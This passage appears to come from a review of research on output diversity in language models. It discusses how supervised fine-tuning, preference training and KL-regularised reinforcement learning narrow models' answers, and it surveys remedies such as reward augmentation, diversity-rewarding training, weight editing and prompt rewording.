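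Mingyi Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) places the main change later, at DPO. Liu compared a Mistral base model with two versions of it, one trained with SFT only and one with SFT and DPO. Each model answered 200 questions ten times, and Liu grouped the answers by the words they shared. All ten answers fell into one group for 0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO. But the average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, so by that count SFT removed about as much variety as DPO did. Grouping by shared words would also put two river metaphors in separate groups if they used different words.

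### What base models already prefer

A large narrowing at SFT has two obvious explanations. The example replies might teach the model a small stock of answers, or the base model might already favour those answers and SFT might only bring the preference out. Fortier and colleagues argue that SFT reveals and amplifies an existing preference.

The clearest evidence for this comes from the census. Base models have trouble with requests, so Parikh read their probabilities directly. For each category, he took the panel's most common answers, usually about six, and checked which one the base model considered most likely. It was the panel's favourite in 56 to 68% of categories, depending on the model, compared with 17% expected by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the favourite's share of the probability among those candidates rose from 44% to 58%. The test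 can't show whether a base model would have preferred an answer outside the candidates, but their order was mostly settled before instruction tuning.

Word frequency only partly explains that order. More common words tend to get more answers within a category (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the panel's favourite has the highest word frequency of the answers models gave in only 14 of the 96 categories. The favourite's share of the answers is also almost unrelated to how common the word is. "Serendipity" is only the 113th most common of the 122 words that models picked when they could pick any word. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues likewise found that frequency in the pretraining text couldn't by itself predict which answers models converge on.

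Word counts also ignore the kind of text a word appears in, which greatly affects what a model writes. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", along with matching sentences about nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The metaphors varied widely, and those for time included a rubber band and a worm. Then they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentences. With that opening, Llama 3.1 8B called time a river in 87% of its completions, while OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B called it a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

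The models were the same under both prompts. Presumably the cheerful opening makes the text look like a chatbot's reply, so the most likely continuation is what a chatbot would write. Recent pretraining data contains plenty of chatbot text, so these base models weren't trained purely on human writing either. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as one reason Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the others.

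Examples in the prompt had a similar effect. After three well-worn metaphors, 99% of Llama's metaphors about time were rivers or thieves. After three less conventional ones, involving a library, a garden and a kettle, the share was only 29%, and the rest were spread over 26 other images. So it is a little misleading to say that a base model "prefers" the river, because the surrounding text determines which images it produces and how varied they are.

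Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, looked at what SFT does to those sets. They asked OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 checkpoints for random numbers in 15 tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die, and began the model's reply in 100 different ways, from "\*drum roll\* Your lucky number is:" to "According to my calculations, the number is". With the base models, the opening made a large difference. One opening mostly produced 7s and another mostly 1s. After SFT, all 100 openings gave nearly the same spread of numbers.

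That spread closely matched one the base model had already produced after one of the openings. DPO and RL then made its most common numbers even more likely. Samanta and colleagues compare the process to a crystal growing from a seed. The pattern was weaker for numbers from 1 to 500, and they couldn't find a seed for colour names or one-word metaphors about time.

The seed is the weaker half of this result. Samanta and colleagues identified it after the fact, by searching the base model's 100 spreads for the one nearest to the outcome, and among 100 candidates one is likely to look fairly close. A prediction made before SFT would be much more convincing. The merging of 100 spreads into one doesn't depend on that search, and it fits what the "Happy to help" prompt did to metaphors. SFT seems to make the model answer in one voice whatever the opening, and that voice has narrow tastes. (West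 is an author of both papers, so they aren't fully independent.)

### Teaching a model to write metaphors

If SFT only reveals preferences the base model already has, the model should produce the river metaphor even when the SFT data doesn't include it. Fortier and colleagues tested this by training the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples of requests and replies, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 used the five test topics or the images that usually go with them.

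The trained model still had clear favourites. It compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map, though its images for hope varied more. On average across the five topics, the most common image accounted for 39% of the answers. The 30 examples may have taught the model slightly more than a format, because Anthropic's Claude wrote them and the model could have picked up Claude's preferences for certain images. But 30 metaphors about other things seem unlikely to teach a model to compare time to a river.

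Training on the format sometimes produced different favourites from those the "Happy to help" prompt had brought out of the same base model. For nostalgia, training produced a photograph, where the prompt had produced a time machine. Training also produced a map instead of a bridge for language, and a compass instead of a light for hope. So the way people get a base model to answer affects which conventional image they get.

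In a further set of training runs, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor for each test topic and watched whether the model picked up its image. The result depended on how common the image already was:

- When they added the most common image, it rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic.
- When they added the sixth most common image, it reached only 1 to 12%.
- When they added an implausible image involving food, it never appeared. Time was a sandwich, nostalgia a cupcake and doubt a piece of sushi left out too long.

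The food images failed even though the model went through the whole training set 14 times and then received exactly the request it had been trained on. It still answered with rivers and shadows. Fortier and colleagues conclude from this that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

Their own follow-up shows that this claim is too strong. They repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training set, and the model learned it from five to seven copies, less than 1% of about a thousand examples. They ran this test only on the topic of time, so other topics might need more copies or fewer. Commercial instruction sets have up to millions of examples, and a phrase their writers like could easily occur dozens of times. The experiment does show that a base model learns some answers far more readily than others.

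The model never repeated the food metaphors, but the average share of the top image still fell from 39% to 32%, an effect that gets little attention in the paper. When Fortier and colleagues retrained all of the model's weights, instead of a small add-on, the photograph's share for nostalgia fell by 47 percentage points, to 32%. These results come from single training runs and could be partly noise, but training on an odd example may make a model's favourite answer less common even when the example doesn't replace it.

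### The same recipe with different data

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared whole training pipelines. They followed the 7B version of OLMo 3 along three routes from the same base model:

- *Think* had SFT on about 2.3 million worked-out answers from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO and RL.
- *Instruct* had SFT on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from a wider range of sources including several GPT models, then DPO and RL.
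- *RL-Zero* skipped SFT and DPO, and its developers applied RL directly to the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from news summaries to short stories. They measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings (1 minus their similarity). The table shows how much of the base model's variety each training stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

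| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, so rewarding checkable answers doesn't have to make a model uniform. However, this training barely changed how the model handled many of the tasks. RL-Zero's stories stayed varied largely because the model hadn't learned to write them differently. A judge model preferred them to the base model's stories only about half the time, whereas it preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories about 97% of the time.

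Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gap between the 62% and 38% losses of variety to the data, since two related teachers offer a narrower range of replies than many sources do. Their case is strengthened by the fact that Instruct's SFT started from Think's checkpoint after SFT, not from the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of its variety, and further SFT on broader data reduced the loss to 38%. If SFT only revealed a fixed preference, a second round of it shouldn't restore variety. However, retraining a narrowed model on any new data might also restore some variety, and nobody ran that comparison.

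The recovery is smallest on the tasks that matter most for open questions. On stories, general requests, ordinary chat and questions about values, the average loss in the published scores is 60% after Think's SFT and 56% after Instruct's. For ordinary chat, the broader data left less variety than the narrow data. Most of the recovery came from tasks such as summaries and mathematics, and some of it came with worse answers. On one set of news articles, a judge model preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 97% of the time after SFT, but Instruct's 20% of the time.

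For stories, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.9 after Think's SFT and 3.2 after Instruct's. By the end of training, it was 2.6 for both. Although the trained models' stories were more similar to each other, their wording was far more varied than that of the base model's stories, which repeated a lot of phrases.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

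A weak model makes many different mistakes, and each one adds to its measured variety. When training removes the mistakes, the score falls, but nobody should miss what has gone. Karouzos and colleagues separated this kind of quality control from real narrowing on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured variety once among all answers ($D_a$) and once among the correct answers only ($D_c$). The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

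$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

On geometry problems, for instance, variety among all answers fell from 0.198 in the base model to 0.101 in the final Instruct model, a loss of 0.097. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.145 to 0.087, a loss of 0.058. So about 60% of the loss was real narrowing, and the rest came from the model making fewer errors.

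The split varies widely between tasks. Karouzos and colleagues put the real narrowing at 83% for requests with checkable formatting rules, 57 to 64% for mathematics, and less than 10% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The base model solved under 2% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, so nearly all of its variety there consisted of broken programs. They report 38% for MBPP, another set of programming problems, but their published scores imply about 62%.

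Losing variety among correct answers is a disadvantage even in mathematics. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers, and this voting method raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

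Nobody can make the same split for stories, because no program can mark a story as wrong. The judge nearly always preferred the trained models' stories, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing. How much is unknown, which matters because sameness bothers people most in stories.

### Switching reasoning off

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning narrows the range of answers, turning it off should make them more varied again. Two studies have tested this, and their results seem to conflict.

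Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. They report that variety didn't recover on any task, and conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and not in the format of its replies. The results for stories support this reasonably well, since variety rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, against 0.540 in the base model. But variety did recover in summaries of a set of forum posts, where the final model's score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Quality fell at the same time, with the share of wins against reference summaries dropping from 38% to 13%, so the recovered variety may have been mostly bad summaries.

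Parikh compared 25 models with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning off raised their average surprisal from 1.54 to 2.10 bits and made 22 of the 25 less conventional. The increase is fairly large, about the same as the difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The two results are compatible because Karouzos and colleagues measured how much a model's answers differ from each other, while Parikh measured how much they differ from other models' answers. Suppose a model always says "cheddar" with reasoning and always says "gouda" without it. Its answers don't vary in either case, but "gouda" gets a higher surprisal because it is less expected.

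The conditions also differed. Parikh switched reasoning off with a setting that the developers provide, and asked for single words. Karouzos and colleagues forced a model that had learned to reason every time to answer without reasoning, and compared whole replies. The census doesn't report how often each of the 25 models repeated its own answers with reasoning off, so the variety within each model's answers may have risen too. For now, switching reasoning off looks like an easy way to get a somewhat less conventional word, but there is little evidence that it helps with a story.

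### Two models from one base

The two DeepSeek models in the census suggest that models with the same base can differ widely in how conventional their answers are. V3.2 is far less conventional than the older V3-0324, which gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2 did so in only 7, and the languages it named included Esperanto and Swahili. The two models' most frequent answers differ in 40 categories. At temperature 0 the gap between their scores shrinks from 1.62 bits to 0.55, so V3.2 differs mostly in how widely it samples and less in which answer it ranks as most likely.

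Post-training alone may not explain the difference, because V3.2 also had a lot of extra pretraining. DeepSeek first trained the shared V3 base on about 840 billion more tokens to make a new base for V3.1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a further 944 billion before post-training began. Most of this extra training was meant to help the model handle long documents and run more efficiently. It seems unlikely to have led the model to name unusual cheeses, but nobody has ruled that out.

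Post-training changed as well. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, trained the final model on the specialists' output, and finished with a single round of RL that mixed all the tasks. DeepSeek had also trained V3-0324 on a reasoning model's output. So training a model on text written by other models doesn't always make it give conventional answers.

### Whether SFT reveals or creates

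Most of this evidence fits the view that pretraining largely determines the possible answers and their ranking, while SFT determines how often the model gives the top-ranked one, by making it reply in the same voice to everyone. This is why a base model can already rank the panel's favourite first in most categories but give it in only a quarter of its answers.

The best-documented exception is "serendipity". The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never produced the word when asked 200 times to pick one. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, and it then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. Parikh searched the SFT data and found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million examples. In some of these, an imaginary tool supplies random words, most often "serendipity". This is only a correlation, and the base model may have had a weak tendency to pick the word that 200 attempts didn't catch. But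 the preference looks much more like something the model learned from the SFT data than something SFT uncovered.

The term "SFT" also doesn't specify where the example replies came from. If a few chat models wrote them, and those models had already lost variety in their own preference training, a model that imitates them faithfully will lose variety too. Some of the narrowing that appears at SFT in OLMo may therefore come from the preference training of the models that wrote the replies. None of these studies tested this by training one base model on replies from many people and another on a chat model's replies to the same requests.

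Researchers also disagree about what developers should do about it. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse instruction data would help much, because the preferences are already there. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking example replies from more models that were trained in different ways. Broader data left Instruct with 62% of the base model's variety after SFT, compared with 38% for Think. But DPO then removed another 23 points, and Instruct finished slightly below Think.

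## How preference training and reinforcement learning narrow the answers

Preference training and reinforcement learning score replies instead of giving the model replies to copy, so any narrowing at these stages must come from the scores or from how the model learns from them. Later papers routinely cite *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) as evidence that RLHF makes replies less varied.

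Two recent theories attribute this narrowing to different causes, one to people's taste for familiar text and the other to the goal that developers set for the training. Both start from the same formula.

### The goal of the training

Developers want replies that score well, but they don't want the model to stray too far from a *reference model*, usually the version that came out of SFT. A model that chases the score alone can lose its grip on coherent language. So the training maximises

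$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model gives reply $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward for it. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\left(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$ over the model's own replies, using natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. The second term is the *KL penalty*, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

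The two terms fit into a single average:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

Apart from a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, between the model and a distribution proportional to the denominator. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The best possible model is therefore

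$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO aims at the same optimum.

### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters reward two things at once, how good a reply is and how familiar it feels:

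$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

They call the second part *typicality bias*, the preference for the more familiar of two equally good texts, and $\alpha$ is its strength. The idea comes from psychological findings that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. A base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity because pretraining fitted the model to an enormous amount of human writing.

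Putting this reward into the formula for the best model turns the familiarity term into a power, since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. The result is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for equally good replies, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Any $\alpha$ above zero makes the power $\gamma$ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution.

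Suppose a reference model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent $\gamma$ is 6. Raising each probability to the sixth power and rescaling so they sum to 1 gives about 0.95, 0.044 and 0.004. The third joke would go from reaching one user in five to about one in 250.

To become as likely as the first joke, the other joke would need an advantage of about 0.55 in true quality, enough for raters judging on quality alone to pick it 63% of the time. Without the bias, it would only need to be good enough for those raters to pick it 52% of the time.

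Among equally good replies, raising their probabilities to the power $\gamma$ works like a temperature of $1/\gamma$. But the power applies to whole replies, while a sampler's temperature applies to one token at a time, so turning up the temperature doesn't exactly reverse the effect.

The theory also has a gap, because the sharpening it describes acts on wordings rather than ideas. In the earlier example, a model has a thousand ways of calling time a river, each with probability 0.0006, and one way of calling it a locksmith, with probability 0.01. The river starts out 60 times as likely as the locksmith. When $\gamma$ is 2, it is only 3.6 times as likely, and when $\gamma$ is 3, the locksmith is more than four times as likely as the river. So if raters rewarded familiar *sentences*, strong sharpening could make the most common idea rarer. To explain why models favor the river, the raters'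 bias has to be for familiar ideas however people word them, and a text's log-probability doesn't measure how familiar its idea is.

### What the HelpSteer ratings show

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each reply's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both replies answered the same request and had equal correctness ratings. For each reply, they computed the average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of preferences in which the log-odds of choosing one reply over another equal the difference in their rewards.

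The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the gap between two replies was one standard deviation, the more probable reply got the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time. With so many pairs, chance can't plausibly explain a result that strong.

It is less certain that this is a preference for *familiarity*. One of two equally correct replies can still be clearer than the other, and a base model probably gives clear writing a higher probability too. Some of the measured $\alpha$ may therefore reflect a preference for better writing.

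Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The models assigned the preferred reply the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but this check did not control for quality. In one of the four datasets, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

A bigger problem is that the test and the formula use different units. The test estimates $\alpha$ from the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula for $\gamma$ uses the log-probability of the *whole* reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, the whole is 100 times the average, so an $\alpha$ of 0.57 in the test corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that lowers $\gamma$ from 6.7 to 1.06. The three jokes would then have probabilities of 0.51, 0.30 and 0.19, a change no user would notice. A much weaker penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.001,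 brings $\gamma$ back to 6.7. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on $\beta$, which the HelpSteer test doesn't measure.

The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gives the bias "a central role" in mode collapse, as the first version of *Verbalized Sampling* did. The evidence so far suggests only that the bias probably exists and makes answers less varied. A direct test would be to remove the bias from the preference data, train a model on the corrected data, and check whether its answers stay varied. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting the reward models to future work.

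### Small gaps and equal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training can narrow answers even if raters have no bias. Their paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference. It compares two replies under the best possible model. The constant $Z$ cancels, leaving

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

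The first term is the reference model's preference between the replies. The second is the difference in reward, divided by $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ magnifies it. Here is what a difference of 0.1 does to two replies that start out equally likely:

| $\beta$ | How many times likelier the better reply becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 |
| 0.001 | about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |

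GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for the penalty. Reward models give fractional scores that hardly ever tie, so with a penalty this weak the best possible model gives nearly all its probability to whatever scores highest. A difference of 0.1 between two jokes' scores may be little more than noise in the reward model, but it is enough to make the best possible model almost always choose the higher-scoring joke. Typicality bias is one source of such differences, and there are surely others.

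The drawback of a stronger penalty is that it favours whatever the reference model already preferred. In one of their examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1, but the reference model makes the common answer nearly seven times as likely. The two are equally likely after training only when $\beta$ is about 0.13. When $\beta$ is well above that, the common answer dominates, and when it is 0.01, the rarer answer is about ten billion times as likely as the common one. Developers can't choose a $\beta$ that makes every pair of good answers equally likely, since the value needed differs from pair to pair.

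In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, by contrast, every correct answer usually gets a reward of 1. The second term is then zero, so two correct answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever $\beta$ is. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method in 15% of attempts, by a rare method in 1%, and otherwise fails. If the penalty is weak, the best possible model almost never fails. It uses the common method 94% of the time and the rare one 6%, which keeps the ratio at 15 to 1.

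This result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. Training makes the rare method six times as frequent and leaves the correct answers as varied as before, but it can't correct an imbalance already present in the reference model. If nine out of ten acceptable metaphors from the reference model call time a river, and every acceptable metaphor gets the same reward, then nine out of ten acceptable metaphors from the trained model will too.

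Researchers disagree about whether a different kind of penalty would help. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest replacing the usual KL divergence with other measures of distance, which they think the field has neglected. GX-Chen and colleagues analysed one popular alternative, KL divergence with the two models swapped. They found that, like the usual version, it keeps the ratio between equally rewarded answers and can lead the model to concentrate on one answer when the penalty is weak. Other measures might still help, since their analysis doesn't rule them all out.

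### Training that misses the target

This describes the best possible model, which real training may never reach. *DISA* (2026) points out that PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, follow the reward in limited steps and never explicitly fit the target distribution. $\beta$ isn't always fixed, either. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first RLHF work on language models raised $\beta$ when the model had moved too far from the reference and lowered it when it had stayed too close.

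Some observed losses don't fit the equal-reward formula. Li and colleagues report that training on verifiable rewards often raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts does. This can't happen at the optimum, because no correct answer becomes less likely there. In a very small experiment with a similar result, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving a single answer. In most of those runs the answer was 1, which had been more likely at the start. Under the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should stay the same, so something in the learning process made the imbalance worse, unless the model had almost never output 2 to begin with.

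Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A model can learn only from answers that it samples, so it gets more practice at common answers. In a simplified model without a KL penalty, they show that two answers drift apart at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = p_1 a_1 - p_2 a_2$$

where $p$ is an answer's current probability and $a$, its *advantage*, is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose one correct answer has probability 0.3, another has 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 goes to wrong answers. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. The common one gets a push of 0.18 and the rare one a push of 0.06, and the gap between them widens although their rewards are equal.

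Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which is somewhat overstated. The push towards collapse weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero. They also write that their equation holds whatever the KL penalty, but a penalty pulls the model back towards the reference. The two papers describe different conditions. With a strong penalty and long training, equally good answers should settle near their original ratio, but with a weak penalty the drift may well outweigh the pull back towards the reference.

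### How the theories fit the measurements

Neither theory covers SFT, which has no reward and no KL penalty, yet several comparisons of training stages found that SFT caused the largest loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues found this themselves when they had the stages of Tulu 3 70B continue poems and measured variety by embeddings. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after SFT 20.8%, and the version after DPO 10.8%. SFT removed more than twice as many percentage points as DPO, but each stage roughly halved the variety that was left. The proportional comparison counts less against the theories and is probably fairer, since some of a base model's variety is text that nobody wants.

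Liu's *The Alignment Tax* is the main evidence that the loss of variety happens during preference training, but even its most favourable count fits poorly with a strong version of the typicality account. After DPO, all ten answers matched on only 4% of questions. With a $\gamma$ of 6, ten draws from the three jokes would all match about 61% of the time. Liu's result looks more like a $\gamma$ only slightly above 1, although grouping answers by shared words may understate the real effect.

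In ordinary preference training the reference model *is* the model after SFT. DPO then sharpens a distribution that SFT has already narrowed, and the losses multiply. Zhang and colleagues' formula hides this because it uses one symbol for both the reference model and the base model that measures familiarity. Separating the two gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

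This still favours familiar replies but no longer has a single exponent $\gamma$.

Raters' preferences can also shape a model before preference training begins. GX-Chen and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on only its best-scoring replies approximates the same target distribution. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, Janus's example of mode collapse, in much this way. If raters favour familiar replies, the best-scoring replies will be more familiar than the full set, and SFT on them will narrow the model without any reinforcement learning. This would help explain why it is so hard to tell whether SFT or preference training causes the narrowing.

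The equal-reward result matches the evidence somewhat better. The OLMo model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of its variety, close to what the formula predicts, but the training hardly changed how the model handled many of the tasks.

### Changing the reward

If the goal of the training favours one answer, developers can change the goal. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a method called MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation). It takes a batch of sampled replies, picks out those with a reward above some threshold, and finds the one among them with the highest reference probability, the *anchor* $z$. Every good reply $y$ then gets the reward

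$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$$

With this reward in the target formula, the reference probabilities cancel and all the good replies become equally likely. The correction can be very small. When $\beta$ is 0.01, a bonus of 0.027 is enough for the rare method in the earlier example, which is 15 times less likely than the common one.

In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both answers about equally often. The improvement was modest on open-ended requests, where GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot conversations and counted its distinct answers to test prompts. The better version of MARA averaged 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 before training, with standard errors of about 0.25. Embedding diversity was 0.193 for both MARA and GRPO, down from 0.220 before training.

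Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by how often that answer occurs in the current batch, which cancels the extra reinforcement that common answers get. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, standard GRPO ended up mostly in one region, while the corrected version found them all. The method depends on counting repeated answers, though, which is harder for stories than for grid squares because stories have no exact identity.

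Both methods can also reward a rare answer only if it appears in the samples, so an idea that the model produces once in ten thousand attempts will almost never receive its bonus.

### Rewarding difference

Other methods reward variety directly. DivPO (Diverse Preference Optimization) uses DPO with pairs in which the preferred reply is rare and high-quality and the rejected reply is common and low-quality. DARLING, a reinforcement learning method, multiplies a reply's quality score by a score for how much it differs from other replies.

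*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA (Mode-Conditioned Diversity Alignment), which adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the model's instructions. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, and each reply can earn a bonus for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five. To avoid rewarding nonsense, the bonus applies only if the reply's quality passes a threshold based on the original model's replies to that prompt. Without a role in its instructions, the trained model gives a single ordinary reply.

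The same paper compares the three methods on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. Variety here is the average distance between embeddings. The last two columns come from a task in which the model reads earlier research and proposes a new paper.

| Version | Variety on Infinity-Chat | Accuracy on seven standard tests | Variety of proposed papers | Quality of proposed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
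| Original model | 0.132 | 62.9% | 0.155 | 4.25 |
| DARLING | 0.203 | 57.9% | 0.541 | 2.33 |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 66.2% | 0.233 | 3.96 |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 73.2% | 0.176 | 3.96 |

Role labels alone don't explain MoDA's impressive result on Infinity-Chat, because its answers were 77% more varied than those of an untrained model with the same labels. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, MoDA gave 40 different shades, and the original model gave about 18. But on research proposals, MoDA barely improved on the original model. DARLING's proposals were far more varied but much worse.

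The paper reports accuracy on the standard tests, which the model takes without any role, but doesn't measure the quality of its varied Infinity-Chat answers. With reasoning switched on, the variety score for those answers rises to 0.909. This means the answers to one request are nearly as different as unrelated texts, and some may not answer the request. On NoveltyBench, which scores answer quality, the score fell from 4.90 to 3.39 in the same setting.

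In one of the printed examples, the prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six samples. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The training had replaced one favourite with a group of similar answers, which counted as diverse when measured with embeddings.

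### Editing the weights

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) change the model after training. They run it on prompts that ask for creativity, such as "Surprise me", and on prompts that don't, such as "Be precise". They roughly estimate each weight's importance by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals passing through it. They then scale up the weights that rank high for the creative prompts but not for the others.

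The edit works to some extent, which neither theory predicts. On a test that asks for ten words as unrelated as possible, it raised six small models' scores by up to 14 percentile points on a human scale. Each model's ten most-used words had made up 25.5% of its output on average, and the edit cut that share by 10.2 percentage points. The effect on longer text was much smaller. When the models invented game-show challenges, the similarity between different models' answers fell by only 6.3%.

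The edit also slightly lowered the models' accuracy, by 3.13 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out any weights that were important for MMLU questions, but accuracy fell by another 0.71 points.

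## Asking for an unusual answer

Few people can retrain a model or edit its weights, but anyone can change the request. The obvious thing to try is to ask for originality, and there are several ways to do it:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| An adjective | Write a creative metaphor about time. |
| A ban on clichés | Write a metaphor about time and avoid clichés. |
| A persona | You are a poet with a startling imagination. Write a metaphor about time. |
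| An unexpected domain | Take the metaphor from a field nobody would expect. |
| An anti-modal instruction | Work out what most language models would write, then write something else. |
| A list of forbidden answers | No rivers, thieves or weavers. |
| A request for something unnamed | Describe an experience of time that has no name yet. |

These forms differ in how much information they give about the answers to avoid. "Creative" gives none, the anti-modal instruction leaves the model to predict them, and a list of forbidden answers states them. This matters because a model normally starts each conversation with no record of its answers to other users. Researchers have tested all of these forms except, apparently, the request for something unnamed.

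### Five rewordings on twelve topics

In the test by Schaeffer and colleagues, 15 models wrote metaphors about time and 11 other topics, such as love, food and the Internet. For each topic, each model answered a plain request 50 times, and did the same for each of five rewordings chosen in advance: an adjective, a ban on clichés, an unexpected domain, a poet persona and an anti-modal instruction.

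All five rewordings made the answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. The poet persona ("You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés") had the largest effect. Averaged across topics, it raised the *effective rank* (roughly the number of directions in which the answers vary) of the 750 pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. Its answers were about a quarter shorter than the plain ones, so extra length doesn't explain the gain.

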